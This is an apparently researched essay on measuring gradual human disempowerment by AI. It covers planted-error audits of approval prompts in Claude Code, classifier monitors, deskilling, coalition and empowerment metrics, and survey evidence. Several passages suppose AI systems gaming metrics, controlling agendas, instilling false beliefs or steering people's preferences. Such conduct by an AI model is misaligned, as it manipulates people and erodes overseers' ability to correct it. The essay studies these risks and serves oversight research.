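overrule rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch

The logs give only the overrule rate, and very different pairs of numbers on the right can produce the same rate. Researchers can measure the second number by inserting cases they know to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security agencies have long done this by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same method to expose rubber-stamping of AI decisions.

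The table gives an invented example of two banks whose staff review 1,000 loan recommendations each. An auditor later adds 40 recommendations that are clearly wrong.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among the 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 10 | 10 |
| Overrule rate | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors that staff catch, out of 40 | 40 | 2 |

The two banks' logs look the same until the auditor plants the errors. Staff at Bank B catch only 5 percent of the planted errors. Dividing the 1 percent overrule rate by 5 percent gives an estimate that 20 percent of the program's recommendations are wrong. The bank could make this estimate without rechecking the original loans. Its staff can still formally refuse any loan, but the program has most of the decision authority.

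### Planted errors in Claude Code

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before it changed how Claude Code asks for approval. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

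The drop within sessions is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that the number of requests wore people down. If the testers had been unable to recognise dangerous commands, they would have done badly throughout. So adding approval steps could make review worse, even though it would increase the number of decisions with a person formally in charge.

Real users may do somewhat better than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had nothing they cared about at risk. The company also had an interest in the result, since it published the test to support replacing most approval requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier stopped 89 percent of the planted commands. The developer Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but points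 out that it missed the other 11 percent.

The formula for the banks doesn't fit these results well. If a 3 percent rejection rate came entirely from users catching 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, about 22 percent of the agent's commands would be dangerous, which is not credible. Users also reject harmless commands because they want the work done differently. To allow for this, a researcher would have to plant some commands known to be harmless and measure how often users reject them.

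Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. This change would have sharply lowered any measure of how many actions a person approves, although the planted errors suggest that most of those approvals had little effect. Users can still reject plans, interrupt the agent, add their own rules and switch auto mode off. This delegation therefore passes the test of whether people can overrule the system and take the work back, at least while users still know what to look for.

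Tests that use planted errors can miss failures too. A commenter on the forum post points out that testers will mostly plant errors they already expect and can easily define. A command to delete a database is easier to spot than a loan program that slightly underrates applicants from one district. To check whether people still control their decisions, an auditor would need to plant changes as subtle as the altered cancellation letter in Yang's experiment, which most people sent.

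The commenter adds that institutions can discourage people from acting on the errors they find. A bank employee may see that a recommendation is wrong but approve it because she would be liable if she overrode it and the loan went bad. Or she may report the error and wait months for a response. So whenever someone catches a planted error, an auditor should record whether the decision changed and how long that took.

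### Working without the system

People can take work back from AI only if somebody can still do it. Researchers can measure this by testing how well people perform without AI before and after a period of using it. Both tests have to exclude AI because results with it may keep improving while people's own skill declines.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues made this comparison in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,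 in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent).

A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. But nobody assigned centres at random to introduce the system, so something else that changed in those months, such as the doctors' workload, may explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors recovered after working without AI for longer. If they did, a hospital could stop using the system and have poorer results for only a few months.

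A decline in individual skill doesn't always mean that a society has lost influence. Few people can calculate a square root by hand, but enough people understand the method that nobody depends on a particular maker of calculators. An indicator should measure whether an organisation, or the country as a whole, still has enough people who could do the work and teach it to others. A hospital could test this with regular drills like the month of hand-made rosters, recording the extra hours they took and the number of shifts that went uncovered.

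People need more than skill to take work back. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about single actions but doesn't show whether people could reverse the whole arrangement. The nurse's hospital could change any shift on any roster if the software allowed it, but still be unable to stop using the software because it had dismissed its scheduling staff and signed a ten-year contract. An indicator of whether people can take work back would therefore need to record how much time and money leaving would take. Both may rise every year while the software, the rosters and the nurses' satisfaction with them stay the same.

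## Formal measures of human influence

Drills and planted errors test one arrangement at a time, such as a hospital's rosters or a bank's loans. Their results have no common unit, so nobody can use them to compare human influence in a hospital and a parliament. Several researchers have tried to define influence mathematically, so that the same calculation would work for any group that makes decisions.

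### Groups that can settle a choice

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. The model counts decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this idea in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* recounts. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end this power. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because one could leave and the other three would still have a majority.

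Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three properties of decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a choice, over time. The first is their distribution, meaning which groups can settle which choices. The second is their minimal size, the smallest number of members who can settle a choice. The third is their composition, meaning how many people and how many AI systems the minimal coalitions contain.

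They also describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's collective influence. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, a hospital might cut its board from five people to three and leave the remaining work to software. Two members rather than three could then settle a choice, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain votes. Under agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who vote.

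In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A board with one member is in that state, and so is a board that has handed every choice to one AI system. But five people who can act only unanimously are also in it, because no smaller group can settle anything. The end state therefore indicates lost influence only if the coalition is very small or includes AI systems.

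RAND treats this end state as the point of irreversibility, but counting coalitions can't show that people would be unable to go back. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives separate reasons for that: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. The hospital that has dismissed its scheduling staff and signed a ten-year contract faces obstacles like the last two, which could arise long before an institution reached the end state.

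### A board with AI members

Suppose the five-seat board gives some of its seats to AI systems and still decides by majority. It always has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three of the five members. The table shows how their composition changes as AI systems take more seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | People who must agree to win without AI votes |
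|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Impossible |

Minimal size is three in every row, so a researcher who tracked only size would detect no change. Composition, however, changes from the first AI seat. With two AI members, the three people can still settle any choice, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people need at least one AI vote to settle any choice, while the AI members can settle every choice on their own.

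The two remaining people might not complain if surveyed. Each still has one vote in five and belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. If the AI members often vote as the people would, a person on the losing side has no more reason to feel powerless than she did when human colleagues outvoted her. Boudreaux similarly says of the wider loss that "it might not even feel like a loss". The people have lost their joint power to settle a choice, which questions about each person's own say do not measure.

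Counting coalitions also ignores how members vote. The sociologist James Coleman warned in a RAND paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), that the power voting rules give to members is useful for predicting behaviour but not enough by itself. Suppose the board has two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The people split two to one in six of their eight possible voting combinations, and the AI pair decides the outcome each time, so it settles three votes in four. The table would still show two AI seats out of five and one all-human coalition.

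In large bodies, the share of all-human coalitions exaggerates the loss. If AI systems held ten seats in a 100-seat parliament where 51 votes are a majority, only about one minimal coalition in 2,100 would be all human, although the 90 people could easily outvote the ten AI systems. The last column of the table is a better guide here. People would need 51 of 90 votes instead of 51 of 100, which is a modest loss.

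A vote cast by an AI system may also reflect a person's wishes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes shareholder voting as a test bed for AI systems that represent people. Mutual fund investors typically leave their votes to asset managers. If an AI system replaced the manager and voted as each investor wanted, investors would gain influence, but the composition measure would count fewer people in the decisive coalitions. To avoid mistaking this for a loss of influence, researchers would have to record who instructs each voter and whether they could change the instructions.

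### When an AI system chooses the motions

Now suppose that all five board members are people, and an AI system only prepares the agenda. All ten minimal coalitions are human, and any three members can settle any choice that comes before them. The counts are the same as for a board with no AI.

The hospital has money for one of three projects. Two members prefer a new ward, then a scanner, then a car park. Another two prefer the scanner, then the car park, then the ward. The fifth prefers the car park, then the ward, then the scanner. If the board compares the projects in pairs and everyone votes by preference, the ward beats the scanner by three votes to two, the scanner beats the car park by four to one, and the car park beats the ward by three to two. Whichever project the software holds back for the final vote will win. For example, if the board first chooses between the ward and the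 scanner, the ward wins and then loses to the car park. The software can therefore determine the result without casting a vote, even though a majority of members freely vote for the winning project.

Preferences don't always form a loop like this. If one project would beat both others, the order of the votes makes no difference, but the software could still leave that project off the list. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three ways to lose influence because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded. The nurse, too, only thought about what her list left out when her ward wanted fixed night teams.

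MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, written with the consulting company TCS, describes AI systems that companies already use to create, rank and present the options that managers choose from. It claims that companies using these systems get better results. Such companies may keep all their decision authority if their executives can change how the system builds the list of options, but a manager who can only pick from the list has lost some authority.

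Researchers could partly fix the counts by treating the agenda as a separate choice. If any two board members may add a motion, ten pairs of people are decisive for that choice. If only the software may add one, the only minimal coalition is an AI system, and the distribution of coalitions across choices shows that the software controls the agenda. Moon and Boudreaux recommend benchmarks that would detect when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people. However, the right to add a motion does little to help a member who doesn't know what the software left out.

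### Influence in bits

Other researchers measure how much a person's actions can change what happens, instead of who holds the votes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure of this sort in 2005 and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a telephone line, for example, can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the world is the line. In symbols:

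Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action and S is the result the person can observe afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. "Max" means that the calculation uses the way of choosing actions that makes this number largest.

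Suppose a woman has four buttons, each of which turns on a light of a different colour, and she presses them equally often. An observer who can't see which button she presses has two bits of uncertainty about the colour (two yes-or-no questions would settle it). An observer who can see the button knows the colour and has no uncertainty. Her empowerment is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four buttons turn on the same green light, both observers know the colour in advance, and her empowerment is zero. In general, a person who can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable results has log₂ N bits of empowerment, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026).

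When the only choice is whether to press one button, empowerment is zero exactly when ΔP, the psychologists' formula for control, is zero. Empowerment is more flexible because it covers many actions and results at once. It also grows with time, since ten presses of the four buttons can produce more than a million sequences of colours, or 20 bits.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, so a woman who never touches the buttons still has two bits of empowerment. This suits human influence, which also concerns what would happen if people wanted something different. Empowerment may also be related to how people feel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. But those people were trying to control something and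 could tell when they failed, unlike most citizens and employees on most days.

Measured empowerment depends heavily on the choice of S. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts towards empowerment only if the person can observe it. If one of the deceived investors in Christiano's story can give four instructions and gets a different report after each one, his empowerment over what he sees is two bits. His empowerment over his companies is still zero if they behave the same way whatever he says. A researcher who used the reports as S would wrongly conclude, as the investor does, that he influences his companies.

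### Buttons without labels

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates a weakness of empowerment as a measure with a remote control whose four buttons each turn a light a different colour. Without labels on the buttons, a woman who wants a blue light has a one in four chance of getting it, but her empowerment is still two bits. This is because the formula includes which button produces which colour, but not whether she knows it.

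A commenter on the post compared playing musical instruments with programming sound waves directly. A programmer can in principle produce any sound, far more than a piano can, but most people would find it much easier to play the tune they had in mind on the piano. By the formula, they would have more influence with the programming language.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment stops her from reaching her goals. She has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot can act in one of two ways. It can give her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals and block the goals. She can then flip one switch or none on each turn, so three turns give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or nine bits of empowerment. Alternatively,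 the robot can freeze the switches and let her reach any one of her goals. She can then reach one of the four on the first, second or third turn, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and block her goals.

Adding switches widens the gap without limit. Similarly, a user of a product with hundreds of settings for colours and notifications would have a high empowerment score even if the company decided everything that mattered to her.

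The standard formulation of empowerment is for one agent, and it doesn't extend directly to several who interact, according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). One person's gain can also be another's loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one simulated person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of the test environments.

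### Power as the ability to attain goals

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham propose an alternative in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They draw on Amartya Sen's idea that what matters is what people are able to do or be, and define a person's power as her ability to attain a wide variety of goals, regardless of which of them she actually has.

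The calculation starts with a list of possible goals. For each one, a researcher estimates C, the chance that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a small reduction for delay. The estimate uses a model of how real people behave, including what they know and how often they make mistakes. Power then combines all the chances:

Power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²)

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as her empowerment. Heitzig and Potham derive the logarithm and the general shape of the sum from several conditions. One is that adding an impossible goal should not change a person's power. Another is that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This second condition requires an exponent greater than one, and they argue that two is the natural choice.

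The table applies both measures to a woman who presses one of four buttons once and might want any of the four colours. For simplicity, it leaves out the reduction for delay.

| Buttons | Empowerment | Chance of getting the colour she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, correct labels | 2 bits | 1 for every colour | 2 bits |
| Four colours, no labels | 2 bits | 1/4 for every colour | −2 bits |
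| Four colours, every label wrong | 2 bits | 0 for every colour, if she trusts the labels | No power (the logarithm has no value) |
| Green whatever she presses | 0 bits | 1 for green, 0 for the others | 0 bits |

Removing the labels lowers the woman's power because she is less likely to get what she wants when she doesn't know what each button does. This answers the unlabelled-buttons objection. If she could press the buttons repeatedly and watch the results, her chances would rise as she learned, and so would her power. In Heitzig and Potham's full version of the measure, scores can't be negative because the person's present situation always counts as a goal she has attained.

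The last row is harder to defend. By this formula, a woman who gets green every time has more power than one who gets a random colour, because she would reliably attain her goal if she wanted green. It is debatable whether she has any influence at all. She ranks higher because the formula gives more weight to reliable outcomes, and that weighting is a value judgement.

Adding options always increases empowerment as long as each one leads to a different result. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes when they face longer menus, so adding options eventually reduces their power. The best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures the person's reliability. For someone with β = 3, that is 19. She would pick the option she wanted 53 percent of the time from a menu of 19 but only 17 percent of the time from a menu of 100. Her power would fall from 2.4 to 1.5 bits, while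 empowerment for the menu of 100 would be 6.6 bits.

Power, as Heitzig and Potham define it, also depends on what people believe. Suppose the supplier of the nurse's scheduling software promised to honour any request made before the tenth of the month, and kept the promise. Even if the software had already been treating early requests this way, she would now know to make them. Her chance of getting the shifts she wanted would rise, and so would her power, while her empowerment stayed the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI system that maximised power by their definition might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain more goals. Power in this sense can therefore rise while people understand their situation less.

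The list includes goals that people might hold as well as those they do hold, so adaptive preferences should not distort the score. When one of the man's two towns closes to newcomers, his power falls from one bit to zero and stays there even after he stops wanting to move.

However, somebody has to choose what goes on the list. If it contains only the four colours, a woman who wants the light off cannot lower the score. A hospital's list might contain every shift pattern on the request form but, like the software, leave out fixed night teams. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that an AI system rewarded for increasing power could game the choice of list.

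### One person's power and a public's

Most of the influence at stake in gradual disempowerment belongs to groups, and adding up individual scores doesn't capture it. In any large democracy, a single vote has almost no chance of changing the tax rate. If the government stopped counting votes, that chance would fall to exactly zero and each voter's power score would barely change, even though the public would have lost the ability to choose a government.

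Heitzig and Potham's main formula combines individual scores, but they mention in a footnote that researchers could score any group's collective power over goals its members share. That version would register both the loss of the vote and the nurses' failure to get fixed night teams, which no nurse can arrange alone. RAND's coalitions, by contrast, are about groups from the start, but they contain no information on whether members care about the choices their group can settle.

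The main formula treats concentrated power as a loss. When the weight on inequality is one, it turns each person's score I into 2^(−I), adds the results and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. Two people with three bits each contribute 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which gives a total of two bits. If one has six bits and the other none, the sum is 1/64 + 1, and the total falls to just below zero, although the two still have six bits between them. In the future Davidson considers most likely, a small group becomes extremely powerful. The average individual score could then rise, but this total would fall if most people lost power.

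### What a real institution would have to record

There appear to be no published scores for a real company, hospital or government on any of these measures. In June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits. The goal-attainment measure has been easier to try in simulation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) reports a test of an earlier version in a gridworld, a simple world made of squares, and recommends trials with real people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations and calculated empowerment in each, along with how much the result of a person's action revealed about which goal she was pursuing. When they grouped the situations in sets of 50, the situation with the highest empowerment also revealed the most about the person's goal in only 58 percent of the sets.

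The coalition model needs the simplest data. A company's rules state who may vote and how many votes a motion needs, so a researcher could fill in a table like the board's within an hour. But rules show only the formal right to decide, so the researcher would have to test each person's review, perhaps by planting errors, before counting that person.

Calculating empowerment requires the probability of each result after each possible action, including actions nobody has taken. The exact value takes a notoriously large amount of computation even for small simulated robots, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) was an attempt to make the calculation fast enough for real ones. To calculate it for a parliament, a researcher would need to know what would have happened after votes that never took place.

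Measuring goal-attainment power requires a list of goals, a model of how people pursue them and a model of how the institution responds. Errors in any of the three change the score. If the model of people assumes that citizens understand their options better than they do, the score will overstate their power, just as empowerment does for the woman with unlabelled buttons. Heitzig and Potham leave estimating power in large settings to later work.

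Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a less demanding score that an organisation could calculate from its own records. It needs only P, the share of cases in which people got what they were after, and q, the share of cases in which the outcome would have satisfied a goal picked at random from the list:

Score = P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

If each goal is equally common, the score is a guaranteed minimum for how much information outcomes carry about what people wanted. Suppose nurses each want one of four shift patterns every month and any roster fits only one of them, so q is 25 percent. If the software satisfies 90 percent of the nurses, the score is about 1.4 bits out of a possible two. If each roster fit three of the four patterns regardless of what anyone asked for, P and q would both be 75 percent and the score would be zero. Most nurses would be satisfied in both cases,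 but only in the first would the rosters demonstrably depend on what they wanted.

The score can be positive even when a system works against people's wishes. In the 25 percent example, software that never gave nurses the pattern they wanted would score about 0.4 bits, because the rosters would still depend on their wishes. An auditor therefore has to check that P is higher than q. The formula also assumes that people form their goals before they deal with the system. An assistant that talked nurses into wanting the pattern it was about to give them would push P towards 100 percent and get a high score. The experiments in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions show that this is a realistic concern.

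Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using the score to monitor a system but never to train it, since a system rewarded for its score would corrupt the measurement. Claude did the derivations and drafted the text under the direction of one of the researchers, but the examples here are simple enough to check by hand.

Software has an advantage over a parliament for all of these calculations because it can be rerun. The nurse's hospital could give the scheduling program last month's data, add a request for fixed night teams, and compare the new list with the old one. If the list stayed the same whatever the ward asked for, the ward's empowerment over it would be zero, and the hospital could establish this without surveying the nurses. It would need a copy of the program that accepts such requests, or the supplier's cooperation.

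## Reading surveys and indicators together

A hospital can test its scheduling software by rerunning it with different requests, but researchers can't do this with a parliament or an economy. For most institutions, they will have survey answers and a few imperfect indicators, which may disagree. To combine them, researchers need to know how strongly each one is evidence for or against a loss of influence.

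### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a reading if human influence is falling, divided by the chance of the same reading if it is not. A ratio above one raises the estimated probability of a loss, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people are losing influence in 200 of 1,000 countries. Before looking at any survey, a researcher would put the chance of a loss in any one country at 20 percent. If satisfaction with freedom holds steady in 80 percent of countries whether or not people are losing influence, it will be steady in 160 of the 200 and 640 of the other 800. People are losing influence in 160 of the 800 countries with steady satisfaction, which is still 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the researcher has learned nothing about whether people are losing influence.

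Now suppose satisfaction holds steady in only 40 percent of the countries where people are losing influence. People are then losing influence in 80 of the 720 countries (80 + 640) with steady answers, or about 11 percent. Steady answers are half as likely in countries with a loss as in countries without one (0.4/0.8 = 0.5), so they are mildly reassuring. Satisfaction falls in 120 countries with a loss and 160 without one, so a fall raises the chance of a loss to 120/280, or 43 percent.

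There is a quicker way to get the same results:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

A 20 percent chance equals odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.5 gives 0.125, which is a chance of 0.125/1.125, or 11 percent.

### What steady satisfaction is worth

How much a researcher can learn from steady satisfaction depends on how people would feel about a loss. In different versions of the gradual-loss story, people don't notice the loss, feel vaguely uneasy or find it too obvious to miss. The table uses an invented chance of steady satisfaction for each version and keeps the chance at 80 percent where there is no loss.

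| If influence is falling, people... | Chance of steady satisfaction | Likelihood ratio | A 20% chance of loss becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't notice, and AI systems keep them content | 95% | 1.19 | 23% |
| are uneasy, mostly about politics | 60% | 0.75 | 16% |
| can see the loss plainly | 5% | 0.06 | 1.5% |

Steady satisfaction is good evidence that a country has not reached the obvious stage of a loss, but weak evidence against the earlier stages. A researcher who doesn't know which stage a loss would have reached has to average over them. If she gives the stages weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the chance of steady satisfaction during a loss is 72 percent. That is 0.9 times the chance without a loss, so her estimate of the probability of a loss falls only from 20 to 18 percent.

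The steady answers also change her view of which kind of loss is more likely. Before the survey, she gave the unnoticed version half the weight. Afterwards it has 47.5/72, or about two-thirds. If satisfaction stays steady for years, most of her remaining belief in a loss will be in the version that surveys can't test.

She shouldn't treat each year's survey as independent evidence, though. Multiplying five ratios of 0.5 would cut her estimate from 20 percent to under 1 percent. But a growing economy could keep satisfaction high in all five years whether or not people had lost influence, so the later surveys add much less than the first.

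### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

It may seem that no survey could disprove a theory that predicts people will be satisfied. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about a sudden AI takeover. The three, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier AI systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare this to a colleague bringing home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, they say, the poison story is implausible.

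The charge applies to gradual disempowerment if proponents count satisfied answers in its favour. In the version of the theory where AI systems keep people content, steady satisfaction raises the chance of a loss slightly, from 20 to 23 percent, but a fall in satisfaction must then lower it, in this case to 6 percent. Someone who says that contentment shows people have been deceived, and that discontent shows they are waking up, can learn nothing from the survey. If the theory allows for either answer equally, satisfied answers count neither for it nor against it.

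A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is partly fair. An argument from incentives, such as Kulveit's point about states that no longer need their citizens' labour, can be a good reason to start with a probability of 20 percent instead of 1 percent. But we can't learn from it whether the loss has begun in a particular country, and it gives no reason to raise or lower that probability as the years pass.

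Proponents can answer the charge by committing to predictions about other measures. The scenario implies that as AI takes over work, people catch fewer of its mistakes, institutions find it harder to return the work to people, and policy follows public opinion less closely. If AI took over most of the work and none of this happened, the scenario would be in doubt, however satisfied people were. Proponents can fairly say that they don't expect these effects on whole states until AI has replaced much more labour. But software already decides work rosters, loans and benefit claims, so they can make predictions about those decisions now.

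### Critics who expect people to notice

Some critics doubt that a loss could go unnoticed for long. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it, such as public resistance. His examples of resistance are the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–12, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s and, more recently, the American screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI. He also cites reactance theory, which holds that people who feel that a freedom they value is under threat become motivated to win it back.

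If Jedlička is right, the freedom and control people report in surveys should fall early, and steady answers would be strong evidence that little has gone wrong. Surveys would then be more useful than they are under the gradual scenarios. But people have to perceive a threat before they react to it. The textile workers could see the machines and their falling wages, while most of the people who received Yang's altered letter sent it. Jedlička himself accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue".

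He also argues that when companies lay people off, the public's reaction depends less on whether AI was the cause than on whom or what people blame. This weakens surveys as an alarm, because people could report less control after coming to believe a widespread story about AI, even in places where AI had taken over nothing.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects people to notice a loss of influence by comparing how others fare. People whom AI exploits would do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied under the essay that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what counts as flourishing. He also pointed out that people can keep the appearance of power after losing the substance. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he no longer has much say in setting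 or spending them.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This is a strong objection to the idea that a loss of power could go unnoticed, at least among people who try to use their power. Charles learned what he couldn't do by trying it, just as the nurse's ward found out about fixed night teams. The commenter adds that later kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked politely. People who have stopped testing their influence might lose it more as those later kings did.

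Some people could also stay satisfied without being deceived. In the same discussion, a co-author of Kulveit's paper imagined people accepting a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. They would know what they were giving up and would still report being content in a survey.

### Four combinations of readings

Survey answers and indicators can each hold steady or fall, which gives four combinations. The indicators here are direct tests of decision authority, such as the share of planted errors that people catch and how long a job takes without the system. The numbers in the table are again invented. They include the 72 and 80 percent chances of steady satisfaction from the earlier example and allow for recessions that lower both survey answers and indicators.

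| Satisfaction | Indicators | Chance if influence is falling | Chance if it is not | A 20% chance of loss becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 22% | 64% | 8% |
| Falling | Steady | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Steady | Falling | 50% | 16% | 44% |
| Falling | Falling | 20% | 8% | 38% |

When surveys and indicators both hold steady, people may have kept their influence, or the researchers may have started measuring too late. If a hospital first surveys its nurses a year after the scheduling software arrives, the nurses may already have lost influence, and the readings could then stay level for a decade. The planted errors may also be too easy to catch, or the software may control which options people see, which neither the surveys nor the indicators measure. To check whether people still have influence, researchers could change what people ask for and see whether the outcome changes.

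When only satisfaction falls, the cause may be a recession, an unpopular government or frightening news about AI. People may also have become more aware of limits that were always there. Or they may have lost influence in an area the indicators don't cover, such as national politics when researchers have only tested workplaces. A decline among people whose household finances got worse, wherever they work, suggests an economic cause. If the decline is mostly among people whose employer handed decisions to AI, researchers should ask them which decision they tried and failed to change, then look up what happened.

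If people gradually lose influence without noticing, their satisfaction should hold steady while the indicators fall. The same pattern would appear if they had happily delegated a chore. Managers may catch fewer errors, for example, because they have sensibly stopped reading rosters that are nearly always right. Davidson even thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that really do serve people's interests. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the hospital could go back to drawing up its own rosters.

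People's wishes may also have changed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is a mathematical paper about someone who relies on an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment as what she could have achieved without the adviser minus what she achieves with it, both judged by the goals she started with. Suppose the nurse wants to work with her chosen colleagues as often as possible. If she could have arranged six such nights a month without the software and gets two with it, the index is four nights. Her goals are unchanged, but she is less able to achieve them. If the software's suggestions had instead persuaded her that mixed teams were better, she would be free to pursue her goal, but the goal itself would have changed. The paper leaves that case to future work. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need a record of what the nurse wanted before the software arrived.

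When satisfaction and the indicators in the table both fall, the chance of a loss is 38 percent, lower than when the indicators fall alone. This is because a recession can lower satisfaction and also lead a hospital to dismiss the staff who knew how to do the work by hand. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios, 1.4 for satisfaction and about 2.9 for the indicators, would put the chance at about 50 percent, because it treats the two falls as independent. With different numbers, two falls could be stronger evidence of a loss than one, so researchers should estimate how often both fall for ordinary reasons before they combine them.

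A small group of people may also be taking power from everyone else. A commenter on the forum post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper thought this more likely than complete disempowerment. To find out, researchers would have to check whether anyone, such as the owners of the AI systems, could still overrule the systems and switch them off.

### When satisfaction becomes the target

All of these ratios assume that nobody is trying to produce a particular answer. Suppose the nurse's hospital starts paying its software supplier a bonus whenever at least 90 percent of nurses say they are satisfied. The software tries many kinds of roster and keeps those that raise the score. It may give out popular shifts in the week before the questionnaire and unpopular ones afterwards, even if nobody at the company intended this.

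Suppose that before the bonus, 85 percent of nurses were satisfied on wards where the manager could change the roster, compared with 70 percent on wards where he couldn't. A nurse's satisfaction was then slight evidence that her ward had influence, with a likelihood ratio for loss of 0.70/0.85, or 0.82. A year later, 92 percent are satisfied on both kinds of ward. Satisfaction is higher than before, but the likelihood ratio is now one, so it no longer provides any evidence about influence.

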